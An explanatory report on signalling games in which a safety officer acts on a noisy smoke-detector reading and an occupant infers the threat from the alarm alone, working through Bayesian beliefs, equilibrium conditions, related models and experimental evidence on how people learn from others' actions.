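# Signalling games in which an authority acts on noisy information and a follower sees only the action

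## The game and the ideas needed to follow it

A safety officer in an office building watches a panel connected to smoke detectors, which sometimes miss a fire and sometimes react to burnt toast. The officer either sounds the evacuation alarm or doesn't. An occupant hears the alarm or hears nothing. She can't see the panel or whether there is a fire, so to decide whether to leave, she has to work out what the officer probably saw on the panel and how far to trust it.

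Game theorists call this a signalling game. One player has private information and acts first; a second player sees the act, draws a conclusion from it and responds. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3* of a game theory course at MIT, gives some economic examples: a worker who gets an education to show employers her ability, an owner who keeps a large share of a company when selling the rest to investors, and a central bank that is tough on inflation now so that markets expect toughness later. In each case the first player knows the fact that matters, whereas the safety officer has only evidence about the fire, which can be wrong.

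Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi (2019), in *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation*, turned the officer's problem into a formal model. The officer is the authority and the occupant is the follower. The hidden state is the fact that matters to both and that neither observes directly, here whether there is a threat. The authority's signal is its private reading of the detector, and the accuracy τ is the probability that this signal matches the state. Accuracy runs from 1/2, a coin toss, to 1, a perfect detector. (A detector that was wrong more than half the time would be just as useful once the officer learned to read it backwards.) The game then runs in six steps:

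1. Chance settles the hidden state: a threat with probability π, no threat with probability 1 − π.
2. The authority privately receives a threat signal or an all-clear signal.
3. The authority acts. It orders an evacuation or it doesn't.
4. The follower sees the action and nothing else, and forms a belief α, the probability she now gives the threat.
5. The follower responds by leaving or staying.
6. Both players receive payoffs, which depend on the state, the order and the response.

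Both players know π, τ and the payoffs, so the occupant knows how good the detector is but not its current reading. Rigos and colleagues also assume that the follower stays unless ordered to leave, which suits people too far from a fire to notice it.

### What "signal" means

Much of the literature, including textbooks, uses "signal" differently from this report. Wolitzky calls the sender's action the signal. So do Battigalli (2025), in *Signaling Games and Equilibrium*, and *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026), where the sender observes her private information and then chooses a signal. On that usage, the alarm would be the signal. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, uses the word more narrowly for an observable trait that a job applicant can alter, such as education. He calls an observable trait that she can't alter, such as age, an index.

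*The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (2026) uses "signal" as the evacuation model does, for a player's private information. The player who proposes a trade has a signal, and the price she quotes conveys something about it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) instead uses "signal" for a rule that gives the probability of each piece of evidence in each state.

Here "signal" always means the authority's private, noisy observation, and the alarm is an action. The noise is detector error, which the officer can't control. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), a "possibly noisy signal" is instead a message that the sender has left vague on purpose.

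### Beliefs, strategies and equilibrium

The probability π is the prior, the belief both players hold before anything happens. Bayes' rule is the formula for revising it in the light of evidence. For an occupant who has just heard an order, it gives

α = π × Pr(order | threat) ÷ [π × Pr(order | threat) + (1 − π) × Pr(order | no threat)].

The numerator is the chance of both a threat and an order, and the denominator is the total chance of an order. If orders are equally likely with and without a threat, α equals π and the order carries no information about the threat.

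The two conditional probabilities depend on the detector's accuracy and on the officer's strategy, which is what she does with each reading. A strategy is a complete plan. The authority's strategy consists of the probability of giving an order after a threat signal and the probability of giving one after an all-clear. The follower's strategy is the compliance rate r, the probability that she obeys an order. A strategy is pure if it involves no randomising and mixed if it does. A player's best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any alternative, given her beliefs and what the other player does.

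There is a circle in this. The officer's best plan depends on how occupants will take an alarm, and how they should take it depends on the officer's plan. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs at which the circle closes. Battigalli's definition has three conditions, each tying together two of the three unknowns:

- the authority's strategy is a best response to the follower's strategy, whichever signal the authority has received;
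- the follower's strategy is a best response given her belief, after every action she might see;
- the follower's belief follows from the authority's strategy by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies.

Beliefs are needed because the older concept, Nash equilibrium, requires only that each strategy be a best response to the other, which allows some odd results. Magazinnik's *Lecture 7*, from another MIT course, gives an example in which one country can send a small fleet, a large fleet or none against another country's island. The defender can see that ships are coming but not which fleet it is. In one Nash equilibrium, the attacker stays home because the defender would fight. But whichever fleet is coming, the defender does better by not fighting, so no belief about the fleet could justify the threat. The second condition therefore rules out this equilibrium.

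The qualification "wherever the rule applies" matters when the officer's plan is never to sound the alarm. An alarm is then an off-path action, meaning one that the equilibrium rules out, and the formula for α divides zero by zero. Battigalli points out that statisticians usually assume this problem away, but game theorists can't, because in a game the probability of the evidence comes from a strategy that someone chose. The occupant may therefore believe anything about an unplanned alarm under this definition. Wolitzky notes that this freedom is why signalling games often have many equilibria.

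These textbook definitions assume that the first mover knows the state, which Battigalli describes as a simplifying assumption. Dropping it takes only a small adjustment. The authority assigns the threat a probability γ_t after a threat signal and a lower probability γ_n after an all-clear. This belief serves as the sender's type, the private information that distinguishes one possible sender from another. Since neither player learns the state before acting, one can replace every payoff with its average over the two states, weighted by γ_t or γ_n. The result is an ordinary signalling game with two types.

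Game theorists sort equilibria by how much the action reveals about the type.

- **Separating:** the officer sounds the alarm after a threat signal and stays silent after an all-clear, so the occupant can tell exactly what the panel showed.
- **Pooling:** the officer does the same thing whatever the panel shows, so the occupant learns nothing and keeps her prior.
- **Partly pooling** (many authors write "semi-separating"): the officer always sounds the alarm after a threat signal and sometimes after an all-clear too, so the occupant who hears it becomes more worried, but less than she would if she could see a threat signal on the panel herself.

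Separation can break down because one type gains by imitating another. Magazinnik shows this with two countries. Country A can start a conflict or leave things as they are, and if A attacks, country B can acquiesce or escalate. Escalating gives B a payoff of −8 in one version of the game and −3 in the other, while acquiescing gives it −4 in both, and only A knows which version they are in. If A attacks only in the first version, B infers from any attack that escalating would bring −8, and acquiesces. A then wants to attack in both versions, since an unresisted attack brings it 4 and restraint brings 0, and the attack no longer reveals which version they are in. A safety officer can face a milder form of the same temptation. If occupants leave whenever they hear the alarm, an officer who dreads a fire more than they do may start sounding it even on an all-clear.

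### Related games

The oldest related model is Heinrich von Stackelberg's 1934 model of two firms that choose their outputs one after the other. In the economist Kerschbamer's summary, the leader gains by committing to a larger output than it would choose if both firms moved at once. The follower sees the leader's action, just as the occupant hears the alarm, but in the basic model the follower has nothing to infer from it, because both firms have the same information about demand.

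Gal-Or (1987), in *First Mover Disadvantages with Private Information*, gave the leader a noisy private signal about demand. This is the authority's game with quantities in place of orders. The leader wants its rival to think demand is low, so it cuts its output. Over a wide range of cases, the follower is better off than the leader. This reversal of the leader's usual advantage comes entirely from the follower's ability to infer the leader's signal from its output.

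In another line of work, the follower sees the leader's action imperfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise of this kind destroys the advantage of moving first. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* shows that this result depends on considering only pure strategies, and that with small noise there is always a mixed equilibrium close to Stackelberg's. *Sequential Equilibria in a Class of Infinite Extensive Form Games* (2026) goes further for the two-firm case, showing that if the noise stays within a narrow enough band, the leader gets nearly its full Stackelberg profit, or more, in every sequential equilibrium (a slightly stricter relative of perfect Bayesian equilibrium). These results do not carry over directly to the officer, because her alarm is perfectly audible and the noise lies between the fire and the panel.

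In Spence's costly signalling, as in the evacuation game, an action is informative when it is worthwhile for some types and not for others. In his example, workers have a productivity of 1 or 2, and y units of education cost the less productive y and the more productive y/2. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else, and y* lies between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get the education, which confirms the employers' beliefs. Spence insists that without the difference in cost everyone would make the same choice. The evacuation game differs in two ways. Spence's workers know their own productivity, while the officer has only a noisy reading. And in the version by Rigos and colleagues, an order costs the authority the same after either signal, but the types differ in how much good they expect it to do.

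In the cheap talk of Sobel and Crawford, the sender's message affects payoffs only through the receiver's response to it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives an example of how a conflict of interest limits communication. The state is 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, the receiver wants an action equal to the state, and the sender wants an action 3/16 above it. If the receiver believed every report, a sender who saw 0 would report 1/4, because that would move the action to within 1/16 of her ideal instead of 3/16. Fully honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium. Sobel and Crawford show that the sender can still credibly report a coarse range in which the state lies, and that the report can be more informative when the players' preferences are closer. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages mean nothing and the receiver ignores them. The officer's problem has the same conflict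 of interest, but sounding an alarm carries a penalty that sending a cheap-talk message does not.

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model of Bayesian persuasion, the sender chooses a rule for producing evidence before any evidence exists, and can't distort or hide the result. In their example, 30 percent of defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wins the most convictions with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three sevenths of the innocent ones. This incriminates 60 percent of all defendants, half of them guilty, so the judge convicts them all even knowing how the investigation works. The sender's power to bind herself to a rule is called commitment. A safety officer who had it would fix in advance how to act on each reading and be unable to depart from that plan. The officer in the basic game can't commit,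 so she does whatever looks best once she has seen the panel.

### Two layers of uncertainty

Kamenica and Gentzkow remark that most models of strategic communication assume a perfectly informed sender. In such models, a receiver who works out what the sender knows also learns the truth. Janssen and Maasland (1997), in *On the Unique D1 Equilibrium in the Stackelberg Model with Asymmetric Information*, study a leader who knows demand exactly. In the one equilibrium that survives their restriction on off-path beliefs, output rises strictly with demand, so a follower who sees the output can work out demand. Gal-Or's follower can also work out the leader's signal in full, unless it is pure noise, but she remains uncertain about demand because the signal is only a noisy estimate of it.

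The occupant is in the same position. If she knows that the officer follows the separating plan, then when the alarm sounds she can be certain that the panel showed a threat, but not that there is a fire. Her belief α equals the officer's own belief, γ_t, which is below 1 for any detector that can be wrong. It can be far below 1 when threats are rare. If there is a fire on one occasion in ten and the detector is right nine times in ten, half of all threat signals are false.

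So an occupant who stays at her desk after an order may have understood the officer perfectly and still think a fire too unlikely to justify taking the stairs. Or she may suspect that the officer sounds the alarm even after an all-clear signal. The two cases look the same from outside, but the direct remedy for the first is a better detector, and the direct remedy for the second is a different plan by the officer. Under any plan, the occupant's belief after an order is a weighted average of γ_t and γ_n, with weights that depend on how often the officer gives orders after each signal. An average can't exceed its larger term, so an order can never make the occupant surer of a threat than a threat signal makes the officer.

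## Setting up the model and working out what the action reveals

How far an occupant should trust an alarm depends on the detector, on the officer's plan, and on what each of them stands to lose. Besides the prior π and the accuracy τ, the evacuation game of Rigos and colleagues has six parameters:

- d_F and d_A: the harm if a threat catches the follower, as the follower and the authority each value it.
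- w_F and w_A: the cost of the follower's leaving, again to each of them. It covers lost work and income, and sometimes legal and insurance costs.
- c: the authority's cost of giving an order, such as calling out the fire brigade. The authority pays it whether or not anyone obeys.
- p: the probability that a threat harms the follower even though she leaves.

The example of the officer and the occupant uses the same numbers throughout. There is a threat on one occasion in ten (π = 0.10), and the detector is right four times in five (τ = 0.8). A threat harms a follower who stays but not one who leaves, so p = 0, and both players value that harm at 1. The follower loses 0.2 by leaving. The authority loses 0.01 by giving the order and another 0.01 if she leaves.

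| What happens | Authority's payoff | In the example | Follower's payoff | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, order, follower leaves | −p·d_A − w_A − c | −0.02 | −p·d_F − w_F | −0.2 |
| Threat, order, follower stays | −d_A − c | −1.01 | −d_F | −1 |
| Threat, no order | −d_A | −1 | −d_F | −1 |
| No threat, order, follower leaves | −w_A − c | −0.02 | −w_F | −0.2 |
| No threat, order, follower stays | −c | −0.01 | 0 | 0 |
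| No threat, no order | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A follower who believes the threat has probability α avoids an expected harm of α(1 − p)d_F by leaving, but gives up w_F. She therefore leaves if α is above w_F ÷ [(1 − p)d_F], which is 0.2 in the example. The authority gives up 0.02 in total for an order that the follower obeys, so it wants her to leave whenever the probability of the threat is above 0.02. When the probability is between 0.02 and 0.2, the authority wants her to leave but she prefers to stay.

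Only the ratios of each player's losses matter, so setting the harm to 1 for both players just fixes the units and doesn't mean that they care about it equally. An authority with w_A = 0.01 may care little about lost work or may dread a fire, and the two cases are identical in the model.

The numbers keep the arithmetic simple, but they are not realistic for a deadly fire. In an illustration, Rigos and colleagues put the harm at $1.5 million, the cost of leaving at $200 to the worker and $100 to the firm, and the cost of an order at $20 per worker. With those figures and a 1 percent chance of harm despite leaving, a worker should leave if the chance of a threat is above about 1 in 7,400. An occupant who leaves only when the chance is at least one in five must be facing a harm much less serious than death.

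### From signals to beliefs

It helps to count cases. Out of 1,000 occasions, the example gives on average:

| | Threat | No threat | Total | Share with a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat signal | 80 | 180 | 260 | 0.308 |
| All-clear signal | 20 | 720 | 740 | 0.027 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 0.100 |

The last column gives the authority's beliefs, γ_t = 0.308 and γ_n = 0.027, so a fire is less likely than not even after a threat signal. The officer sees a threat signal with probability 0.26 and an all-clear with probability 0.74.

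These beliefs can now replace the signals. Let γ stand for either of them, and let r be the compliance rate. If the officer stays silent, her expected payoff is −γ, because nobody leaves and a threat does harm of 1. If she gives an order, it is −γ(1 − r) − 0.01r − 0.01: the harm to those who stay, the cost of those who leave, and the cost of the order. The difference is her gain from ordering:

r(γ − 0.01) − 0.01, or in general r[γ(1 − p)d_A − w_A] − c.

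With full compliance (r = 1), her loss from giving an order is 0.02 whatever the panel shows. Her loss from staying silent is 0.308 after a threat signal and 0.027 after an all-clear. Giving an order therefore reduces her loss by 0.288 after a threat signal and by 0.007 after an all-clear.

The follower's payoffs reduce in the same way. If she knew the officer's belief γ, staying would give her −γ and leaving −0.2, so she would leave at γ_t and stay at γ_n. Eliminating the hidden state leaves a standard signalling game in which the officer has type γ_t with probability 0.26 and type γ_n with probability 0.74.

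Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, use the same device for a sender who can inflate a report at a cost. They define the sender's type as the probability the sender privately assigns to the state. The receiver first forms a belief from the report, then updates it with any evidence of her own. The occupant in the basic game has no such evidence, so she stops after the first step.

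The replacement works because the officer's action depends on the fire only through the panel. Cohen and Li (2026), in *Cursed Rationalizability*, point out that the replacement can fail under a looser solution concept, which lets a player suspect that others' actions vary with the state in ways their information can't explain. For instance, an occupant might suspect that the officer can smell smoke as well as read the panel. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium rules out that suspicion. If the officer really can smell smoke, the modeller should include the smell in the officer's signal.

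### Modelling choices

Rigos and colleagues assume that both players know τ, although they concede that an evacuee knows it only "to a certain extent". Without this assumption, the occupant would need a belief about the detector as well as one about the fire, and the officer would need a belief about the occupant's belief. The assumption seems fair for people who have worked in a building for years and less so for hotel guests. It also affects the occupant's decision. An occupant who thinks the detector is right only 60 percent of the time puts the probability of a threat at 0.143 and stays, even if she is certain that the officer saw a threat signal, whereas she would leave if she knew the true accuracy.

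Using a single τ for both kinds of error is another simplification. A real detector has a hit rate h (how often it reacts to a threat) and a false-alarm rate f (how often it reacts to nothing), and the two needn't add up to 1. The formula is then γ_t = πh ÷ [πh + (1 − π)f]. In the example, raising h from 0.8 to 0.9 raises γ_t from 0.308 to 0.333, while cutting f from 0.2 to 0.1 raises it to 0.471. When threats are rare, false alarms matter more for belief. We can't see this difference with a single τ, but using one keeps the algebra short and doesn't change the method.

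The follower can leave only when ordered to, which isolates the order's effect, and Rigos and colleagues regard people who can't see the danger for themselves as the hardest case. This restriction could matter a great deal in practice. They recall that people in the World Trade Center in 2001 were told to stay, and that some survivors' accounts describe lives saved by leaving anyway. The restriction is harmless in the example because an occupant who hears nothing has no reason to leave.

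All four values could differ between the players, since an employer and an employee may value a life or a day's work differently. In the example, the conflict comes entirely from the cost of leaving, which is 0.2 for the occupant and 0.01 for the officer. This fits an occupant with a deadline that the officer doesn't share. The gap can also run the other way. Rigos and colleagues suggest that travellers at an airport lose little by walking out, while the authority has to answer politically and legally for emptying the terminal. The authority would then be the one reluctant to evacuate.

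A model needs at least two signals and two actions for an action to reveal anything, and with two of each, the action can reveal the signal exactly. With more signals than actions, the action cannot reveal every signal exactly. In *Strategic Observational Learning*, Migrow (2023) gives players signals that can be any number but only two actions, so an action can show at most which range the signal fell in. The same would be true if the panel showed smoke density on a scale of one to ten and the officer could only sound the alarm or not.

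An action can reveal more when there are more actions to choose from. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) includes a benchmark in which players take turns naming a number, and each wants hers to match the sum of all the signals so far. Each player adds her own signal to the previous number, so no information is lost. A modeller should therefore match the number of actions to the real alarm system, because this choice alone can determine how much the follower can learn.

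Some hazards require the authorities to make more than one decision. The *Warning Compliance Model*, by Wiens, Mahdavian and colleagues, describes flood evacuation with a forecast that changes over time, phases in which the danger grows or recedes, and two groups with different exposure. A model of a fire alarm in one building doesn't need these additions, but a flood gives the authorities time to revise a warning, and people by the river need a different message from people on the hill.

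### What an order reveals

Let m_t be the probability that the officer gives an order after a threat signal, and m_n the probability that she gives one after an all-clear. Orders then come with total probability 0.26m_t + 0.74m_n. An order coincides with a threat with probability 0.08m_t + 0.02m_n, since 80 of the 1,000 occasions combine a threat with a threat signal and 20 combine a threat with an all-clear. Bayes' rule gives the follower's belief:

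α = (0.08m_t + 0.02m_n) ÷ (0.26m_t + 0.74m_n).

With general parameters, the numerator is π[τm_t + (1 − τ)m_n] and the denominator is the total probability of an order.

Suppose the officer always gives an order after a threat signal (m_t = 1). What the occupant should believe then depends on how often the officer also gives one after an all-clear.

| Probability of an order after an all-clear (m_n) | Orders per 1,000 occasions | Orders with a real threat | Follower's belief α |
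|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 80 | 0.308 |
| 0.219 | 422 | 84 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 |

The middle row comes from setting α to 0.2, the point at which the occupant is indifferent between leaving and staying. The equation (0.08 + 0.02m_n) ÷ (0.26 + 0.74m_n) = 0.2 gives m_n = 0.028 ÷ 0.128, or about 0.219. If the officer gives unsupported orders more often than that and the occupant knows it, the occupant should stay. At a rate of 0.219, the 162 extra orders per 1,000 occasions catch only about four more threats. They also account for a little over half of the total fall in α that unsupported orders can cause, so credibility falls fastest at the start.

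This belief is a weighted average of γ_t and γ_n. The weight on γ_t is λ, the share of orders that follow a threat signal, which is 0.26m_t ÷ (0.26m_t + 0.74m_n):

α = λγ_t + (1 − λ)γ_n.

Since λ lies between 0 and 1, α lies between 0.027 and 0.308. In the middle row of the table, λ is 0.616.

For α to fall to 0.027, the officer would have to give the order only after an all-clear, which an officer who maximizes her own payoff won't do. Her gain from ordering, r(γ − 0.01) − 0.01, rises with γ as long as anyone obeys, so if an order is worth giving after an all-clear, it is worth more after a threat signal. Rigos and colleagues conclude that m_n can be above 0 only if m_t is 1. This narrows the range for α to between the prior, 0.1, and γ_t, and means that the total probability of an order is enough to describe the officer's whole strategy.

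If the officer's strategy is never to sound the alarm, perfect Bayesian equilibrium puts no limit on what an occupant believes after hearing it. Rigos and colleagues keep the belief between γ_n and γ_t here too by using sequential equilibrium, which treats a surprising action as the limit of ever rarer mistakes. The officer must have made any such mistake after one of her two signals, and neither signal supports a belief outside that range.

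### What silence reveals

The same reasoning gives the follower's belief when she hears nothing:

[0.08(1 − m_t) + 0.02(1 − m_n)] ÷ [0.26(1 − m_t) + 0.74(1 − m_n)].

If m_t is 1, the first term on each side of the division vanishes, the factor (1 − m_n) cancels, and the belief is 0.027. So when the officer always sounds the alarm after a threat signal, silence tells the occupant that the panel showed an all-clear, however often the officer also sounds it without cause. Unsupported orders make silence rarer without changing its meaning. (If m_n is also 1, silence never occurs, and the problem of the unplanned alarm returns in reverse.)

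If an officer is at least as likely to order an occupant to leave after a threat signal as after an all-clear, an occupant who receives no order puts the probability of a real threat at or below the prior of 0.1. This is below the 0.2 threshold for leaving, so she would stay even if she were free to go. The model's ban on leaving without an order therefore does not affect her choice in this example. It would matter if the burden of leaving were small enough that she would want to leave based on the prior alone.

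The occupant's beliefs after an order and after silence, weighted by how likely each is, must also average to her prior. With m_n at 0.219, she hears an order with probability 0.422 and then believes 0.2. She hears nothing with probability 0.578 and then believes 0.027. The weighted average is her prior, 0.1. Kartik and colleagues call it a fundamental property of Bayesian updating that nobody can expect new information to move their own belief in a particular direction. The officer's plan can move the occupant's two possible beliefs further apart or closer together, but it can't make her more worried on average.

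The occupant can read silence this way only if they know that someone was watching the panel and could have acted. Cavatorta, Guarino and Huck, in *Social Learning with Partial and Aggregate Information*, studied investment decisions in which participants lacked that kind of knowledge. Participants saw how many people before them had invested but not how many had declined, and they didn't know their own place in the queue. A low count could mean that many had declined or that few had yet had the chance to invest. Similarly, if the occupant isn't sure that the officer is at her desk, a quiet alarm could mean that she chose not to sound it or that she wasn't there.

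### An authority that ignores the follower

Banerjee, and separately Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, introduced models of observational learning in 1992. These models provide a non-strategic baseline for seeing what strategy adds. People act one after another. Each has a private signal, sees what others did earlier, and wants only to make the right choice for herself. The first mover's action reveals something about her signal, but she doesn't act in order to reveal it.

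With two people, the officer decides whether to walk out of the building, and a colleague sees whether she does. If leaving costs the officer 0.2, she goes after a threat signal and stays after an all-clear. A colleague who sees her go puts the probability of a threat at 0.308 and follows. If leaving costs the officer only 0.02, she walks out after either signal, because even γ_n is above 0.02. This low cost is enough to make her action uninformative, although nobody has tried to influence the colleague. The colleague therefore keeps her prior of 0.1 and stays.

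In this benchmark, the officer's plan depends only on her own belief and costs, so the colleague can work it out from those. In the evacuation game, her gain from an order depends on r, which depends on what occupants infer from orders. The strategic part of her behaviour is any difference between her plan in that game and what she would do with no one watching.

Being watched doesn't always change how a player acts. In Migrow's model, two players choose repeatedly between two actions, and each sees the other's earlier choices. A patient player might make a choice that looks slightly wrong now to learn more from the other's reply. Migrow shows that if the set-up treats the two sides of the question symmetrically, there is always an equilibrium in which both players do what looks best at the moment, however patient they are. If the signals are asymmetric and the game has no end, no such equilibrium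 exists for players with any patience. But each of these players cares only about her own choices and would use the other to get information. The officer, who learns nothing from the occupant, wants to influence what the occupant does, and symmetry doesn't remove that motive.

### Whether people draw the inference

All of this assumes that the occupant does the arithmetic, or behaves as if she did. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) instead models players who correctly predict how often others take each action, but underestimate how far those actions depend on what the others know.

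Their simplest example is a used car that costs $1,000 and is equally likely to be worth $3,000 or nothing to the buyer. The seller knows which it is and values a good car at $2,000, so will sell only a worthless one. A buyer who overlooks how the seller's willingness to sell depends on the car's quality may buy it. The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value and pays too much.

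A number χ between 0 and 1 measures the error. It is the probability a player gives to others acting without regard to their information. At χ = 0 she follows Bayes' rule in full, and at χ = 1 she learns nothing from what others do. In between, her belief is a weighted average of the correct answer and the prior. For an occupant who hears an order, it is

(1 − χ)α + χπ.

If the officer gives orders only after a threat signal, the probability the occupant assigns to a threat after an order falls from 0.308 at χ = 0 to 0.1 at χ = 1. Once χ exceeds 0.52, it is below 0.2 and she ignores the order, even though the officer is sincere. Eyster and Rabin compared their model with data from a range of experiments and found that, with one exception, every value of χ between 0 and 0.6 fitted better than full rationality. This is good evidence that people infer too little from others' actions, but it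 is less useful for predicting what the occupant will do, because she leaves at some values in that range and stays at others.

People also seem to read too little into silence. Eyster and Rabin consider politicians who can reveal or hide past indiscretions. Fully rational voters would assume the worst of anyone who kept quiet, so every politician would disclose. Cursed voters give quiet candidates some benefit of the doubt, so candidates with moderately bad secrets keep them. A 1989 experiment by Forsythe, Isaac and Palfrey supports this prediction. The mistake does the occupant no harm, because her estimate ends up between 0.027 and 0.1 and she stays at either value.

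There is good reason to doubt that this evidence applies to alarms, because the occupant has already heard the alarm. A bidder in a sealed-bid auction has to work out what it would mean if everyone else had bid less, which she hasn't seen. Eyster and Rabin themselves suspected that people think harder about actions they have observed, and Cohen and Li (2022) built a theory on this idea in *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium*. Their players overlook what hypothetical events would reveal but draw correct conclusions from events they see.

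Cohen and Li illustrate their theory with two traders and three equally likely states. The first trader gains from a trade in states 1 and 2 and loses in state 3, and the second trader's gains and losses are the reverse. The first knows whether the state is 3, while the second knows only whether it is 1. Suppose the state is not 1 and both must decide at once. A fully cursed second trader thinks the first is as likely to accept in state 2 as in state 3, so she expects to gain 0.5 and accepts. But the first accepts only in state 2, so she loses 1 whenever they trade. If she sees the first trader accept before she decides, the theory predicts that she will rule out state 3 and refuse.

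A rival extension by Fong, Lin and Palfrey predicts the same behaviour in both versions, because its players update slowly even on what they see. For an occupant who knows that the officer orders evacuation only after threat signals, Cohen and Li's theory gives a belief of 0.308 and the rival theory gives a lower one. The auction evidence that Cohen and Li cite supports their theory, because bidders who can watch one another make smaller errors than bidders who submit sealed bids. If they are right, surveys that ask people how they would respond to an evacuation order may understate how much they would infer from a real one. Rigos and colleagues note that much of the existing evacuation data consists of such stated intentions.

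Cohen and Li (2026) review evidence that the winner's curse persists despite high stakes and moderate practice, and fades only among very experienced bidders. Construction managers who bid for contracts for a living did no better than students in a laboratory auction. This effect of experience is a difficulty for any theory that combines the error with equilibrium, because people with enough experience to know how others behave often have enough to notice their own mistakes. Most occupants have heard very few real alarms, so they are probably closer to inexperienced bidders.

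Laboratory studies of observational learning test inference from visible actions more directly. In a typical experiment, participants take turns guessing which of two states holds, and each sees a private signal and the earlier guesses. Weizsäcker (2010) pooled 13 such experiments in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* Participants should have gone against their own signal whenever it was more likely wrong than right, given everything they could see. On average, they did so only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1. An earlier version of the paper reports that when participants should have followed others, they earned 53 percent of the possible payoffs, hardly better than guessing at random.

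Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, replied that part of this gap came from Weizsäcker's method. He had calculated the best choice from how often each state and signal occurred in the data, but the participants were using the true probabilities, which the experimenters had told them. When they applied his method to simulated players who made small random errors but held correct expectations, it gave a figure of 61 percent for how often those players chose well in such situations, when the real figure was 88 percent.

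They then repeated the analysis with the true probabilities, on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 participants, about 95 percent of them shared with Weizsäcker's data.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices when others' actions should prevail | 44% | 60% |
| Probability that one's own signal is wrong at which half of participants abandon it | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Participants still relied too much on their own signals, since the second figure should be 0.5. But they lost little money by it, making 87 percent of what the best choices would have earned when they should have followed others, and 93 percent when they should have followed their own signal. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also mention one large experiment of their own, with almost 20,000 observations, in which the bias nearly disappeared. The correction seems convincing insofar as it shows that the bias is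 real but moderate.

*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2022 study by De Filippis and colleagues in which people gave too much weight to their own signal only when it conflicted with what others had done. In the paper's own experiment, groups of eight guessed the colour of an urn over 20 rounds, with private signals that were right 60 percent of the time. Those who saw the others' guesses did significantly better than those who saw only their own signals. Seeing others' guesses helped even when everyone could already see all the signals, so the guesses added no new information. People apparently use others' choices as evidence already processed by someone else. The paper also cites an experiment with groups of two, the size closest to the evacuation game, in which seeing the other player's guesses made no significant difference.

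People can also infer too much from what others do. In an experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker in which four people moved at a time, later participants should sometimes have gone against the crowd, because many of the choices they saw rested on the same earlier evidence. They rarely did, and would have done better on average by ignoring everyone else. An occupant who hears one alarm from one officer has no duplicate evidence to count twice, so her risk is inferring too little.

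These experiments don't quite show how large that danger is, because most of them measure how people weigh others' actions against a private signal, and the occupant in the basic game has no private signal. She might still underrate the alarm because the evidence behind it is someone else's. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which two people each discovered relevant information and could share it. Participants responded much less to what the other person had found than to equally relevant information they had found themselves, even when the experimenter passed the information on perfectly, and even when participants saw it with their own eyes. If the same holds in an office, occupants who could see the officer's panel would still be less worried by a threat signal than the officer is.

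## Finding the equilibria with two signals and two actions

An occupant who reads alarms correctly still needs to know how often the officer sounds them without cause. The officer's willingness to do that depends in turn on how often occupants obey. Solving the game takes five steps:

1. Take the compliance rate r as given, and find how high the officer's belief must be before an order is worth giving.
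2. Discard any plan in which the officer gives orders more often after an all-clear than after a threat signal.
3. Find how high the occupant's belief must be before leaving is worth it.
4. Try every combination in which nobody randomises, and check whether either player would want to change.
5. If no such combination has orders in it, look for an equilibrium in which both players randomise, by finding the probabilities that leave each of them indifferent.

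The officer's plan has to cover both signals, although she will see only one of them. This is because, as Slantchev (2008) explains in his lecture notes *Game Theory*, what a player would have done as another type represents the other player's expectations. Even when the panel shows a threat, how the occupant interprets an alarm depends on what the officer would have done after an all-clear.

### The officer's threshold and the occupant's

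The officer's gain from an order, r[γ(1 − p)d_A − w_A] − c, is zero when

γ = (w_A + c/r) ÷ [(1 − p)d_A],

and she orders if her belief is above that figure. In the example the threshold is 0.01 + 0.01/r. It is 0.02 if everyone obeys, 0.03 if half do and 0.11 if one in ten does. The officer pays for the order regardless of the response, so low compliance raises the price of each departure she obtains. If nobody obeys, no belief is high enough to justify an order.

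It is often easier to work backwards and calculate how much compliance the officer needs to justify an order after each signal. After a threat signal, her belief of 0.308 justifies an order if r is above 0.01 ÷ (0.308 − 0.01), or 0.034. After an all-clear, her belief of 0.02703 justifies one only if r is above 0.01 ÷ (0.02703 − 0.01), or 0.587.

| Compliance rate r | Officer's best plan |
|---|---|
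| Below 0.034 | Never order |
| Between 0.034 and 0.587 | Order after a threat signal only |
| Above 0.587 | Order after either signal |

The officer's orders are most informative when occupants are only moderately obedient. Very obedient occupants tempt her to sound the alarm on thin evidence.

For the second step, an order worth giving after an all-clear is worth even more after a threat signal, so m_t is at least m_n.

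The third step uses the occupant's threshold for leaving, k_F = w_F ÷ [(1 − p)d_F]. In the example, k_F is 0.2, and her belief reaches this threshold as long as the officer gives orders after no more than 21.9 percent of all-clears.

### Trying the combinations without randomising

With two signals and two actions, the officer has only four plans that involve no randomising. In the example they fare as follows.

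| Officer's plan | Occupant's belief after an order | Occupant's best response | Officer's best reply to that | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order after a threat signal only | 0.308 | Leave | Order after either signal | No |
| Always order | 0.1 | Stay | Never order | No |
| Order after an all-clear only | 0.027 | Stay | Never order | No |
| Never order | Bayes' rule doesn't fix it | Stay, if the belief is below 0.2 | Never order | Yes |

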